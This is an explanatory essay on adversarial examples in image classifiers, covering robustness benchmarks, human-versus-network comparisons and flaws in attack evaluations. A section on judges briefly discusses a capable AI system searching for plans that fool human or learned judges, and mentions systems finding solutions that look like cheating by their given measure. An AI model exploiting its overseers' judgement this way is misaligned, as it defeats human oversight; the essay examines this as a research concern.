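The best detector in that study did much better. It caught 93.5 per cent of the original generated images, 92.8 per cent after sharing and 64.3 per cent after scanning or photographing. Its overall accuracy, counting real photographs, was 89.6 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for people judging everyday scenes after some practice. So at least one detector had learned signs that survive ordinary damage, and it outperformed people. However, it had trained on part of the same collection of images, and nobody in the study attacked it.

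The general-purpose models that did well on portraits were also unstable. Kim and colleagues ran each model six times with different sets of examples, and on average a model changed its answer at least once for about a quarter of the pictures. For some models, much of this was random variation that also appeared when the examples stayed the same. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable, but it still changed its answer on 11.4 per cent of the pictures, and an attacker could change more than the examples.

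### Average accuracy and the worst case

A classifier can score high on a test and still be fooled by an attack. The test estimates how often the classifier is right about typical pictures, but an attacker needs only one allowed version of a picture that the classifier gets wrong. Even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture has an astronomical number of allowed versions. If a classifier were wrong about only one in every billion billion of them, random testing would almost never find a mistake. There would still be an astronomical number of mistakes, and an attacker may be able to use gradients to find one.

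*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. The correct rule is very simple, because a point's distance from the centre is enough to classify it. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its learned boundary was a slightly squashed sphere that cut through the true spheres in places, so some points on each sphere were on the wrong side. Random points almost never landed in those places, but an attacker could search for them.

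Programs that play Go have a similar problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, a program that plays better than any person, won 97 per cent of its games against it. Training the opponent took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo was far better than people on average but still had weaknesses that a determined opponent could find. It had them even though Go programs learn by playing against strong opponents, which might be expected to make them more resistant to attack than an image classifier.

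People may have equally serious weaknesses that nobody has found, because researchers can't attack a human brain as thoroughly as they can attack a classifier. But an unknown weakness in people doesn't make a classifier more robust, so the fourth premise still needs its own evidence.

### If the classes are far enough apart

One argument for the fourth premise doesn't depend on any existing network. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that if pictures of different classes are always far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Let X_i be the set of all possible pictures of class i. The classifier chooses the class whose nearest picture is closest to the one it receives:

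$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \;\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$$

Suppose that pictures of different classes always differ by more than 2ε, and an attacker changes a picture of a horse by at most ε. The changed picture is within ε of the original and more than ε from every picture of any other class, since otherwise the original would be within 2ε of a picture of another class. The nearest class is therefore still "horse".

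The proof doesn't depend on what people see, so this classifier still labels the altered picture "horse" even if it looks like a dog to everyone. That would make it harder to fool than people if the correct label is based on fact, but if the label is based on perception, it would be the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in networks that ignored changes to handwritten digits.

Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four data sets, using the l-infinity norm. The table gives them in steps out of 255, and the last column gives the smallest distance between any two training pictures of different classes. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes together.

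| Data set | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 51 | 188 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 16 | 54 |
| SVHN | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 2.6 | 46 |

All four data sets pass once a few duplicates and very noisy pictures are removed from the last two. Distances between test pictures and training pictures of other classes are slightly larger. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but the data set would also pass at the usual 4/255.

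These distances show that the classes are separated in the sample, but they don't prove separation among all the pictures that the sample came from. The l-infinity norm counts only the largest single difference, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere. Suppose someone made 60,000 CIFAR-sized pictures of random noise and labelled each "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin. Almost certainly, every pair would be more than 200 steps apart, so the collection would easily pass the test. Yet no classifier could do better than guess on new pictures, because the labels would be unrelated to the pictures.

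Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if very similar pictures of different classes exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should still be possible. They also cite two studies that used another method and found no unavoidable robust error on standard data sets at the usual budgets. Their point about the test sets is fair, but a sparse sample can easily miss similar pictures of different classes. Zhang and Sun smoothed the same kind of data instead of using it as it was, and concluded that the CIFAR-10 classes overlap at only 2/255. Both conclusions depend heavily on what the researchers assume about the gaps between the pictures they have.

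With perception-based labels, people have already found close pairs. Bartoldson and colleagues' attack turned some CIFAR-10 pictures into clear pictures of another class without changing any pixel value by more than eight steps. If the original counts as a horse and the altered picture as a dog, no classifier can be robust at both, because they are within eight steps of each other. With fact-based labels, the pair is a problem only if a camera pointed at a real dog could have produced nearly the same picture, and nobody knows how often that is possible.

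Even if the classes are separated, the proof doesn't give a way to find the classifier. That classifier compares the altered picture with every possible horse and dog, while a real program has only the training pictures. An altered test picture of a horse is at least 48 steps from any dog, cat or truck in the CIFAR-10 training set, but it may be even further from the nearest horse in that set. The two spheres have the same problem. They are perfectly separated, but a network trained on a million points still learned a boundary in the wrong place.

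Yang and colleagues think better training could close much of this gap. The robust networks they examined were much more accurate on attacked training pictures than on attacked test pictures, which suggests the networks had partly memorised the training set. On two data sets, the researchers added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. Accuracy improved on both clean and attacked test pictures.

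## Whether to match human perception or go beyond it

Suppose a better-trained classifier still labeled a picture of a horse "horse" after a small perturbation had made everyone see a dog. One researcher might praise it for being harder to fool than people, while another might call it broken. They could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what a classifier is for. Its purpose could be to match human perception, to give the correct label even where people get it wrong, or to answer only when its confidence is high.

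For a typical adversarial example, the aims of matching human perception and going beyond it don't conflict. If an altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to everybody, a good classifier should confidently answer "cat" under either aim. The choice matters only when the perturbation also changes what people see, which may be why researchers could put it off for so long.

### Seeing what people see

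Stanislav Fort wants machines to see the content of images the way people do. He thinks an adversarial example shows where a network failed to learn this human skill from its training images. He also wants to copy human vision for a practical reason, which is that the brain seems to him unusually good at solving problems in which rare cases matter, such as driving. If so, people are the only working example of what others are trying to build.

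Matching people is also the easiest aim to check. Anyone can look at a picture and see whether a classifier agrees with them, without needing other evidence of what it shows, such as a biopsy or the photographer's account.

Zack M. Davis says in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a change that alters a robust model's answer should also alter a human's. A program that always outputs "horse" meets this condition because no change alters its answer. So does the classifier that still answers "horse" when everyone sees a dog. To match people, a classifier must also change its answer when they change theirs, which the overly stable digit classifiers of Tramèr and colleagues failed to do. Davis's condition therefore rules out a classifier that is easier to fool than people but allows one that goes beyond them.

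### Following the facts

The best argument for going beyond human perception is that people can agree and still be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of the number 91, which isn't prime no matter how many people think it is. Likewise, if a network can detect something in a retinal photograph that doctors can't, it would be odd to train it to lose that ability just to match them. On this view, human labels are only a substitute for the facts, and a classifier that matched them perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them.

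*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a related reading of the work of Ilyas and colleagues on faint but predictive patterns, in which adversarial examples arise because gradient descent is "too smart" rather than too dumb. On this reading, the network has found patterns that do predict the label, and the testers are responsible if their tests didn't measure the behaviour people wanted. This doesn't make faint patterns safe to rely on, but it means a network isn't necessarily mistaken when it uses something people can't see.

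One reader objected that, by the essay's argument, programs that learn a game by playing against themselves shouldn't have this weakness, but the Go program KataGo does. Who wins at Go doesn't depend on human labels, so training on facts evidently isn't enough to make a system hard to fool.

Another reader doubted that the facts people care about are stable enough for a robust classifier to exist. The reader gave the example of predicting whether a business plan will make a profit, since a tiny change to the plan can eventually make an enormous difference to the outcome. The reply was that some function from plans to profits still exists, but our tools approximate it well for normal plans and badly for contrived ones. Both points seem right. If every small edit changes the facts, a classifier that tracks them has to change its answer just as often, so it shouldn't be judged on stability.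 Photographs are easier because editing the pixels doesn't change what was in front of the camera.

The harder problem is telling an insight from an error, since both look like disagreement with people. A third reader made a similar point about AI systems that carry out plans. A solution that looks brilliant by the measure the system was given can look like cheating to its programmer. When a network and doctors disagree about a scan, a biopsy can show who is right. Without such evidence, a designer might never learn that a classifier was right where everybody else was wrong.

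### Declining to answer

A classifier can also say nothing when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, declining costs d, and the classifier's answer has probability p of being right. Answering then costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should answer only if

$$p > 1 - d$$

If a wrong answer is twenty times as bad as passing the picture to a doctor, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 95 per cent likely to be right. The labels in *VisAlign* reflect this aim by treating "uncertain" as the correct answer for some pictures. The aim is attractive because people also say when they can't make out a blurred shape, whereas most classifiers have to pick a class.

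However, this aim depends on one of the others, because a classifier's confidence has to be about a particular question. It could assign a high probability to people seeing a dog in an altered picture and still be unable to predict which animal the photographer saw. The classifier also needs a reliable estimate of p, and an attacker who can change a network's answer can often raise its confidence in the wrong answer too.

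### A road sign, a scan and a content filter

Three invented cases bring out the differences. In each of them, people looking at the image get the facts wrong.

| Case | Match people | Follow the facts | Decline when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop sign altered so that drivers read it as a speed limit | "Speed limit" | "Stop" | Slow down, or hand over to the driver |
| A scan showing a tumour that radiologists miss | "Healthy" | "Tumour" | Ask for another test |
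| A generated picture that looks like a real injury, in a filter for gory photographs | Hide it | Show it, because nobody was hurt | Send it to a moderator |

For the road sign, what the sign actually is matters most, because drivers on the crossing road expect the car to stop. Matching human perception has some merit even here, since the driver behind has misread the sign too and won't expect the car to brake, but the car should handle that by braking gently and still stopping. If the alteration has covered every trace of the original sign, no classifier can identify it from the picture, and the car would need a map. Declining to classify the sign is of limited help, because a moving car must still either brake or keep going. If it hands control to the driver, the decision goes to a person who has misread the sign.

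The medical scan is the clearest case for matching the facts rather than human perception, since a classifier that matched radiologists would miss the same tumours they do. Declining to classify also works well here, because a better test exists and there is often time to do it. But an attack may remove the classifier's advantage over doctors. A hospital might therefore want a classifier that aims to match the facts, and a rule that sends the patient for another test whenever the classifier and the radiologist disagree.

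For the content filter, what a picture really shows is nearly irrelevant. The filter exists to spare its users unpleasant sights, and a convincing fake can upset them just as a photograph would, while a photograph of a real injury upsets nobody if it is too blurred to recognise. The filter should therefore match its users' perception, which may differ from the labellers'. But if the same website also wants to catch fake photographs presented as news, matching its users would be useless, because the harmful fakes are the ones users believe. Letting either filter decline to classify doubtful pictures would allow a new attack, in which someone uploads thousands of them to swamp the moderators.

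Whether a classifier should match human perception or go beyond it therefore depends on how a wrong answer does harm. It should match human perception if the harm comes from what viewers see, and identify what is actually there if the harm comes from the real object or situation. CIFAR-10 can't show which aim is right, because nobody relies on a classifier's labels for its images.

### Robust networks that disagree with people

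Adversarial training may help a classifier match human perception, since perturbations designed on robust networks fooled people far more often than those designed on ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues tested this idea more severely, using pictures that robust networks classified differently from one another.

They used four ImageNet networks of different designs, all trained at the usual budget of 4/255, with robust accuracy between 42 and 62 per cent. For each picture they chose two of these networks and assigned them different target classes, such as "lion" for one and "garbage truck" for the other. An image generator turned 130 numbers into a picture, and a search program adjusted the numbers to minimise

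$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

Here x is the picture, the first term contains the probability that one network gives to its target class A, and the second contains the probability that the other network gives to B. The sum approaches zero only when both probabilities are close to one. The generator kept the pictures recognisable. In earlier experiments that changed the pixels directly, people often saw nothing recognisable in pictures that two robust networks classified differently.

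The team ran the search eight times for every pair of networks and every ordered pair of classes from a list of eight, and added some runs where too few pictures qualified. They kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement for each combination, 1,008 in all. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 of these and marked every answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Used to predict one person's choice | Correct predictions |
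|---|---|
| One of the four networks, on pictures designed against it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four networks, on pictures designed against the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all the pictures | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other nine viewers | 85.0–86.8% |

Ambiguous pictures don't explain the result in the first row. On pictures that all ten viewers put in the same class, the four networks agreed with them between 45 and 55 per cent of the time. When a viewer was certain, the majority of the other viewers gave the same answer about 93 per cent of the time, while the networks still did no better than chance.

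The four networks had to average about 50 per cent in predicting viewers' choices because of the experiment's design, but one could have done much better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating viewers whose preferences came from one of the networks, and that network predicted the simulated choices 86 to 88 per cent of the time. No network stood out with real viewers, although two of the four weakly matched people on a measure that took account of confidence.

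The 17 other networks agreed with each other 67.2 per cent of the time, almost the same rate at which they agreed with people. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, and neither did larger ones. With only 17 networks, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, but these results give no reason to expect that more robust networks will agree with people more.

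Showing people pictures to which two networks give opposite labels is an efficient way to find errors, because if viewers agree on one of those labels, at least one network has failed to match them. But the search kept only the pictures on which networks disagreed most, so the results don't measure how often robust networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs. They also don't show that people are more reliable under attack, because nobody searched for pictures that would divide one participant from the rest. The networks did much better on pictures designed against other networks, so being the target clearly affects performance. Reznik and colleagues accept that individual people may have hidden weaknesses of the same kind.

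The networks also didn't fail at anything they were trained to do. Adversarial training teaches a network to give stable answers for images close to real photographs. These pictures could be far from any photograph, where the training doesn't directly determine the boundary between lions and garbage trucks. Robustness and agreement with people are therefore separate properties, and a designer who wants agreement has to measure it against people's answers.

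### What a network will accept as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked even further from photographs. They asked which pictures, out of all possible ones, a network would confidently call a cat. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c:

$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

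D is the number of values in a picture. To collect examples, the team started from random noise and repeatedly changed it in the direction that made "cat" more probable, stopping when the network was more than 90 per cent sure. They then estimated how many dimensions the examples spread over. If a set of pictures differed only in overall brightness, it would have one dimension. The main measure was the participation ratio,

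$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where each λ is the amount of variation in one of D independent directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and D if it is equal in all of them.

| Network | Values per picture | Dimensions of real photographs in a class | Dimensions of what the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 10 | About 3,060 |
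| CLIP, small pictures, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 135,000 |

The CLIP network learned to match pictures with captions, so the team used a similarity score for it instead of a probability. A second measure of dimension, which can underestimate the true value but not overestimate it, also gave far higher figures for the networks than for photographs.

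Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. A set that spreads in nearly every direction passes close to every point, so a photograph of a dog always has something nearby that the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified model with ellipsoids in place of the real sets, each missing dimension adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random picture. The squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that has all of them. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 1.7. The model therefore explains why more dimensions should make a network easier to fool, but not why attacks of the usual size succeed.

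The better evidence comes from 18 networks of varying robustness. Networks whose perceptual manifolds had fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy, and pictures lay further from those manifolds. Even in the most robust networks, the manifolds had far more dimensions than photographs do, and only the handful of classes with the fewest dimensions showed some resemblance to human perception. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that nobody will solve adversarial examples without reducing the number of dimensions to the human level.

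The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The search starts from noise, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If small changes are enough to make a network confident, its examples will keep most of that noise and have a high measured dimension. The dimension may therefore be another measure of how easy a network is to fool, not the cause. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figures describe existing photographs, not every image that people would accept as an example of a concept. People still see a cat after someone adds faint noise in any of the 3,072 directions. When the team gave CLIP a string of gibberish instead of a caption, the dimension was about the same as for real descriptions, so it may measure little about any particular concept.

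Still, no person would call those noise pictures cats, and the ordinary network was more than 90 per cent confident that they were. This is a problem for a classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is low, because even a 90 per cent threshold wouldn't stop the ordinary network from answering. Robust CIFAR-10 networks are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident on photographs they classify correctly, so the same threshold would make them decline to answer on many pictures they get right.

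### When the judges can be fooled

Matching people is a good aim only as long as people are good judges. Davis's essay warns against using a learned judge of actions as the target of an enormous search. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, asked how adversarial training could make such a judge safe. The training needs a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for every attacked input. With pictures, ε sets the limit, and the attacked picture keeps the label of a nearby photograph. But an AI system much more capable than people might be able to do almost anything, so no small limit would cover its options, and a designer can't assume that two similar plans are equally good.

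The designer could instead ask people to judge each plan. Dai pointed out that this would be slow and expensive, and that people's judgement of what is good may also have adversarial examples. He cited Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's finding that small changes to a picture can fool people. A system that copied its judges perfectly would also approve whatever they wrongly approve.

The danger comes from the search. Suppose people wrongly approve one bad plan in a million. That hardly matters in everyday use, but a search through a billion bad plans would find about a thousand that people approve. If any of those looked better than every good plan, the search would select it. A more accurate copy of human judgement wouldn't help, because it would reproduce the same mistakes.

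The vision experiments only weakly support this worry. Participants saw each picture for less than a second and named an animal, whereas someone judging a plan can take a week and ask for advice. A persuasive but false argument may be a closer parallel to an adversarial example, and more time to read it doesn't always help people see that it's false.

Most replies addressed another part of Dai's comment, his claim that networks rely too much on fine detail. One commenter answered that this goes away as networks grow, citing a test that uses pictures combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. People go by shape 96 per cent of the time, and ViT-22B, a very large network, did so 87 per cent of the time, more than any earlier network. Dai suspected that its designers had been trying to do well on this test, in which case the result may not be due to its size.

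The same commenter argued that human vision isn't built for unfamiliar situations either, and that people cope with them by reflecting, experimenting and telling each other what they have learned. If so, a classifier should aim to match the judgment of a group of people with time to deliberate, rather than one person's first reaction. But a group, like a panel of people looking at an altered picture, can correct only the mistakes that its members don't share.

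Dai suggested going beyond adversarial training and solving what he calls metaphilosophy, roughly the question of how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it reliable. People could then use the answer to find and repair the flaws in their judgement before a machine copies them. Another commenter thought this was impossible, because anyone who asks "What is good?" is already relying on the concept of good. That seems too pessimistic, since people do discover faults in the faculties they are using. For example, they learned that the two grey squares in Adelson's illusion match, even though the squares still look different. But they could check the pixel values, and nobody has a similar way to check whether a plan is good.

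## How to measure robustness near the human level

The usual test of robust accuracy compares each answer with the label the picture had before the attack, but that label becomes less reliable as networks approach the human level. Researchers have several ways to repair or replace the test, each with a weakness.

### The current scores

In July 2026, Bunzel recorded these top scores on the RobustBench leaderboard:

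| Test pictures | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (l-infinity) | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (l2) | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 (l-infinity) | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (l-infinity) | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All four networks use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a filter to an adversarially trained network. The filter acts on features, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. If a feature is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average, so small changes near the average have no effect. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and better results may exist elsewhere.

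The attack causes only part of the gap between these scores and 100 per cent. A network also fails the test on any picture it misclassifies before the attack. The best ImageNet network loses about 21 points this way and about 17 to the attack, and some of the 21 are probably due to wrong labels in the dataset.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90 per cent on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, because some of them no longer match their labels. They leave open how common such pictures are in other data sets, so nobody knows what a perfect observer would score on ImageNet at 4/255.

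### Leaving out invalid pictures

The simplest correction is to drop the pictures that no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 altered pictures that fooled their best network were invalid. Dropping these leaves 9,273 pictures, of which the network classified 7,371 correctly. Its score rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, and the estimated human score from 90.46 to 96.46 per cent.

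The gap between people and the network hardly changes, from 16.8 points to 17.0. Both scores were bound to rise, because the team removed only pictures that the network had got wrong and chose them mainly by which ones people had got wrong. The published averages imply that people gave the original label for about 83 per cent of the valid pictures and 14 per cent of the invalid ones.

The set of invalid pictures depends on the network under attack, because AutoAttack designs new perturbations for each one. A horse that turned into a dog in this test might still look like a horse after an attack on another network, while a different picture no longer shows its original object. If every team uses the same 9,273 photographs, attacks on new networks will make some of those invalid too, but if each team removes its own invalid pictures, the teams are no longer testing on the same set.

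The team also checked only the network's failures. If a picture of a horse is altered until everyone sees a dog, a network that still answers "horse" is scored as correct. The overly stable digit classifiers of Tramèr and colleagues would therefore pass this test easily.

An invalid picture doesn't show that the network was robust on the original photograph, because a different perturbation within the budget might have fooled the network while leaving the horse recognisable. If a second search found such perturbations for 300 of the 727 photographs, the network's score would drop from 79.49 to 77.0 per cent.

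### Attacks that keep the content

An attack could do this second search from the start, accepting only perturbations that fool the network without changing what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues call for such attacks but leave their design to later research.

A program could predict, during the search, whether people would still give the original label. But this program is another classifier with mistakes of its own, and the search will tend to find pictures it wrongly accepts. A program that never made such mistakes would already have solved the problem the test is about.

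The other option is to ask people. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a procedure and a set of images for testing attacks that have no norm limit, where only human viewers can confirm that the changes are hard to see. Such tests need many judgements. If people correctly tell altered pictures from real ones in 52 of 100 independent judgements, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 62 per cent. With the same success rate over 10,000 judgements, the range narrows to about 51 to 53 per cent.

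*SCOOTER* tests whether people notice a change, which is stricter than requiring that the picture still show the same thing. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, people looking for alterations noticed most of those at 4/255, so a rule against noticeable changes could exclude many standard ImageNet attacks. To compare classifiers with people, it makes more sense to ask viewers what the altered picture shows.

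### Any picture that people agree on

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) drops the budget and proposes a contest in which defenders submit classifiers and attackers submit pictures of birds or bicycles, made however they like. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggests taking photographs, using 3D software, combining images in an editor or using an image generator.

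The task, telling birds from bicycles, is deliberately easy. People can do it reliably, and ordinary networks can do it perfectly on unaltered photographs. A classifier may answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. A panel of people looks at each submitted picture, and the organisers discard it unless everyone agrees that it clearly shows a bird or a bicycle, but not both.

A defence loses if it mislabels even one picture that the panel labels unanimously. It can abstain on any number of the attackers' pictures, but the organisers require it to label at least 80 per cent of a private set of clean pictures correctly, so that it can't abstain on everything. Attackers have full access to each defence, including its code and weights. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, and attackers would share the rest.

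The organisers began with a warm-up that used fixed attacks, including small pixel changes, rotations and shifts. They scored each classifier on the 80 per cent of pictures it was most confident about. An ordinary ImageNet network got every clean picture right but only 1.6 per cent of those altered by one of the pixel attacks. A December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100 per cent against every attack. The organisers began verifying it and preparing the full contest, but that contest doesn't seem to have taken place.

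The perfect warm-up score is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues had expected some entries to withstand the fixed attacks but fail against others, so they wanted attackers who could respond to each defence.

The unanimity rule keeps classifiers from being judged on unfair pictures, but no classifier can beat a panel whose answers are used as the correct labels. To compare the classifier with individual people, the organisers would have to test people outside the panel on the same pictures.

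A larger panel also makes the test easier if every judge must accept a picture, because more pictures are rejected. If each judge independently finds a certain picture clear 95 per cent of the time, three judges will all accept it 86 per cent of the time, but ten judges only 60 per cent.

Letting a classifier abstain also makes it harder to compare with people. Suppose the panel agrees on 1,000 attacked pictures, and a classifier labels 300 of them correctly and abstains on the other 700. It has made no mistakes and would remain undefeated in the contest, but people recognised all 1,000. Comparisons that use this design should report how often the classifier abstains on attacked pictures, as well as how often it is wrong.

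### Pictures that divide the networks

Human answers are expensive, and most are of little use for telling which of two good networks is closer to people. If the networks agree on 98 per cent of pictures, labelling 1,000 random pictures will produce only about 20 answers that favour one over the other. It is more efficient to search for pictures on which the networks disagree and show people only those.

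Reznik and colleagues did this with robust ImageNet networks and found that people agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people. They also describe earlier experiments with smaller pictures, in which people tended to agree with a robust network when it and an ordinary one gave different answers. The method can therefore detect improvement as well as the remaining gap between networks and people.

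This method needs no correct label in advance and no perturbation budget. Reznik and colleagues' search program also doesn't use gradients, so a network can't look robust merely because its gradients are unhelpful. It does need each network's class probabilities, which some commercial systems don't reveal.

The quality of the human answers matters more than usual because they are the only standard. Reznik and colleagues included five obvious pictures and showed 30 pictures twice to see whether people contradicted themselves. They excluded four of 64 participants for careless answers, based on these checks and other signs such as very fast responses.

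The scores are hard to interpret. They depend on which networks were used to make the pictures, and people have to choose between two labels even if neither fits. The method also counts the human answer as correct, so it can measure how far a network's answers are from people's but can't show that the network has surpassed them.

In principle, researchers could use the search to find pictures that fool people instead of networks. But each search tries 22 pictures per round for up to 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 in total. With ten viewers per picture, a single search could take 110,000 human answers, about eleven times as many as the whole study collected.

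### Facts recorded with the picture

To show that people as a group are wrong, a test needs labels that don't depend on what viewers see. Rendering software can produce such labels in large numbers. A designer puts a 3D model of a bicycle in a virtual scene and chooses the camera position and lighting, and the software draws the picture. The scene file lists every object, so nobody has to look at the picture to label it.

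The attacker can then alter the scene instead of the pixels, for example by turning the bicycle, moving a lamp or putting a fence in the way. The bicycle is still there, so the label remains correct. If people mistake it for a fence and a classifier doesn't, the classifier has done better.

But a correct label can still make an unfair test, since no viewer can recognise a bicycle hidden behind a wall. The designer can have the software count the bicycle's visible pixels and require a minimum, but those pixels might still show only a piece of tyre that could belong to another vehicle. Somebody also had to decide that the 3D model counts as a bicycle, which is harder if it has three wheels or an engine.

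Questions about measurable properties avoid some of these problems. The designer could ask which of two blocks is closer to the camera, or which of two surfaces has the darker paint. The scene file gives a definite answer, and there are no disputes about what belongs to a class. However, good performance on blocks may be weak evidence of how well a classifier recognises animals or tumours.

Rendered pictures can also bias the comparison towards either people or the network. A network trained on photographs may fail because the pictures look artificial. One trained on pictures from the same software may succeed by learning quirks in how that software draws shadows. A fair test would render its pictures with software not used for the training data, and would include photographs of scenes whose contents someone had measured in person.

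### Consistency without an answer key

Sometimes neither people nor records can supply a trusted answer. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checking whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. They found, for example, that a strong chess program could give opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions. At least one evaluation had to be wrong, so they could detect the error without knowing the correct evaluation.

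They also applied the idea to forecasts and legal decisions. In 2024, Paleka and other researchers reported that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to make more accurate ones. Consistency can therefore be a useful sign of accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

The same idea could work for images. Suppose a clinic takes two photographs of the same eye a minute apart, and a classifier estimates the patient's sex from each. If its answers differ, one of them is wrong. Let d be the share of pairs on which the answers differ. Every such pair contains at least one error in two photographs, so

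$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \frac{d}{2}$$

If a classifier gives different answers for a patient's sex on 4 per cent of pairs of photographs of the same patient, it must be wrong on at least 2 per cent of the photographs, because one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. The same reasoning applies if an attacker alters both photographs within a set limit to make the answers differ, because the changes don't affect the patient's sex.

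Consistency checks give only a minimum for the number of errors a classifier makes. A program that always answers "male" never contradicts itself, but it is wrong about every woman. The checks also require knowing how the correct labels of two images are related. A mirror image of a cat is still a cat, but a mirror image of a left hand looks like a right hand. Consistency checks can therefore disprove a claim that a classifier is very accurate, but they can't establish that it is more accurate than people.

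### When the attack is too weak

Even a test with perfect labels overstates robustness if the attack misses mistakes that a better one would find. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, introduced the multi-resolution defence behind Fort's lecture demonstration. They reported accuracy of about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, rising to about 78 and 51 per cent when they added adversarial training.

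In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used the defense's public code to train the version without adversarial training. They then tried increasingly strong attacks on 100 test pictures from each data set, keeping the budget at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
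| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD designed on a simplified copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the defence's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

When they counted a picture as a failure if either this attack or another they had developed succeeded, the scores were 10.9 and 13.6 per cent. The sample was only a hundred pictures, but sampling error can't explain a drop from 62 to 11 per cent. Most of the robustness that AutoAttack had measured came from its failure to find mistakes.

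Evaluators can also underestimate robustness. An earlier version of this evaluation reported almost no robustness, but Fort found that the attack could change pictures by more than the rules allowed. It ran in up to 20 rounds, each of which could add another 8/255 to the previous round's picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. His preliminary test of a stronger version, within the proper budget, found robustness of more than 20 per cent on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked pictures and use a separate program to check them.

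The corrected evaluation doesn't cover the adversarially trained version, which wasn't public, so outsiders haven't tested the higher claims of 78 and 51 per cent. The filter in *MeanSparse* should also be tested with an attack designed for it, because the filter blocks gradients wherever it replaces a feature with its average, and AutoAttack relies mainly on gradients.

### What a claim has to state

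A claim that a classifier is "more robust than people" can be true or false depending on details that its wording leaves out. At a minimum, it has to state these:

| What to state | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| The task | A network can beat people on pictures covered with shapes and lose to them on mosaics. |
| The source of the labels | If everyone mistakes a fly for a bee, "fly" is right by biology and wrong by consensus. |
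| The definition of an error | Answering "horse" when a perturbation makes everyone see a dog is right by the original label and wrong by what people see. |
| The perturbation budget, with its norm | Perturbations that spread over a whole photograph barely affect people at 2 steps out of 255, but can make them see another animal at about 20. |
| The viewing time | People who glimpse a spider may take it for a snake, and correct themselves with a longer look. |
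| The number of people, and how their answers are combined | If an altered picture fools each viewer one time in five, independently, it fools the majority of a panel of five about one time in 17. |
| The attacker's access to each side | One robust network was right 86 per cent of the time under a transfer attack and 46 per cent under a white-box attack. |

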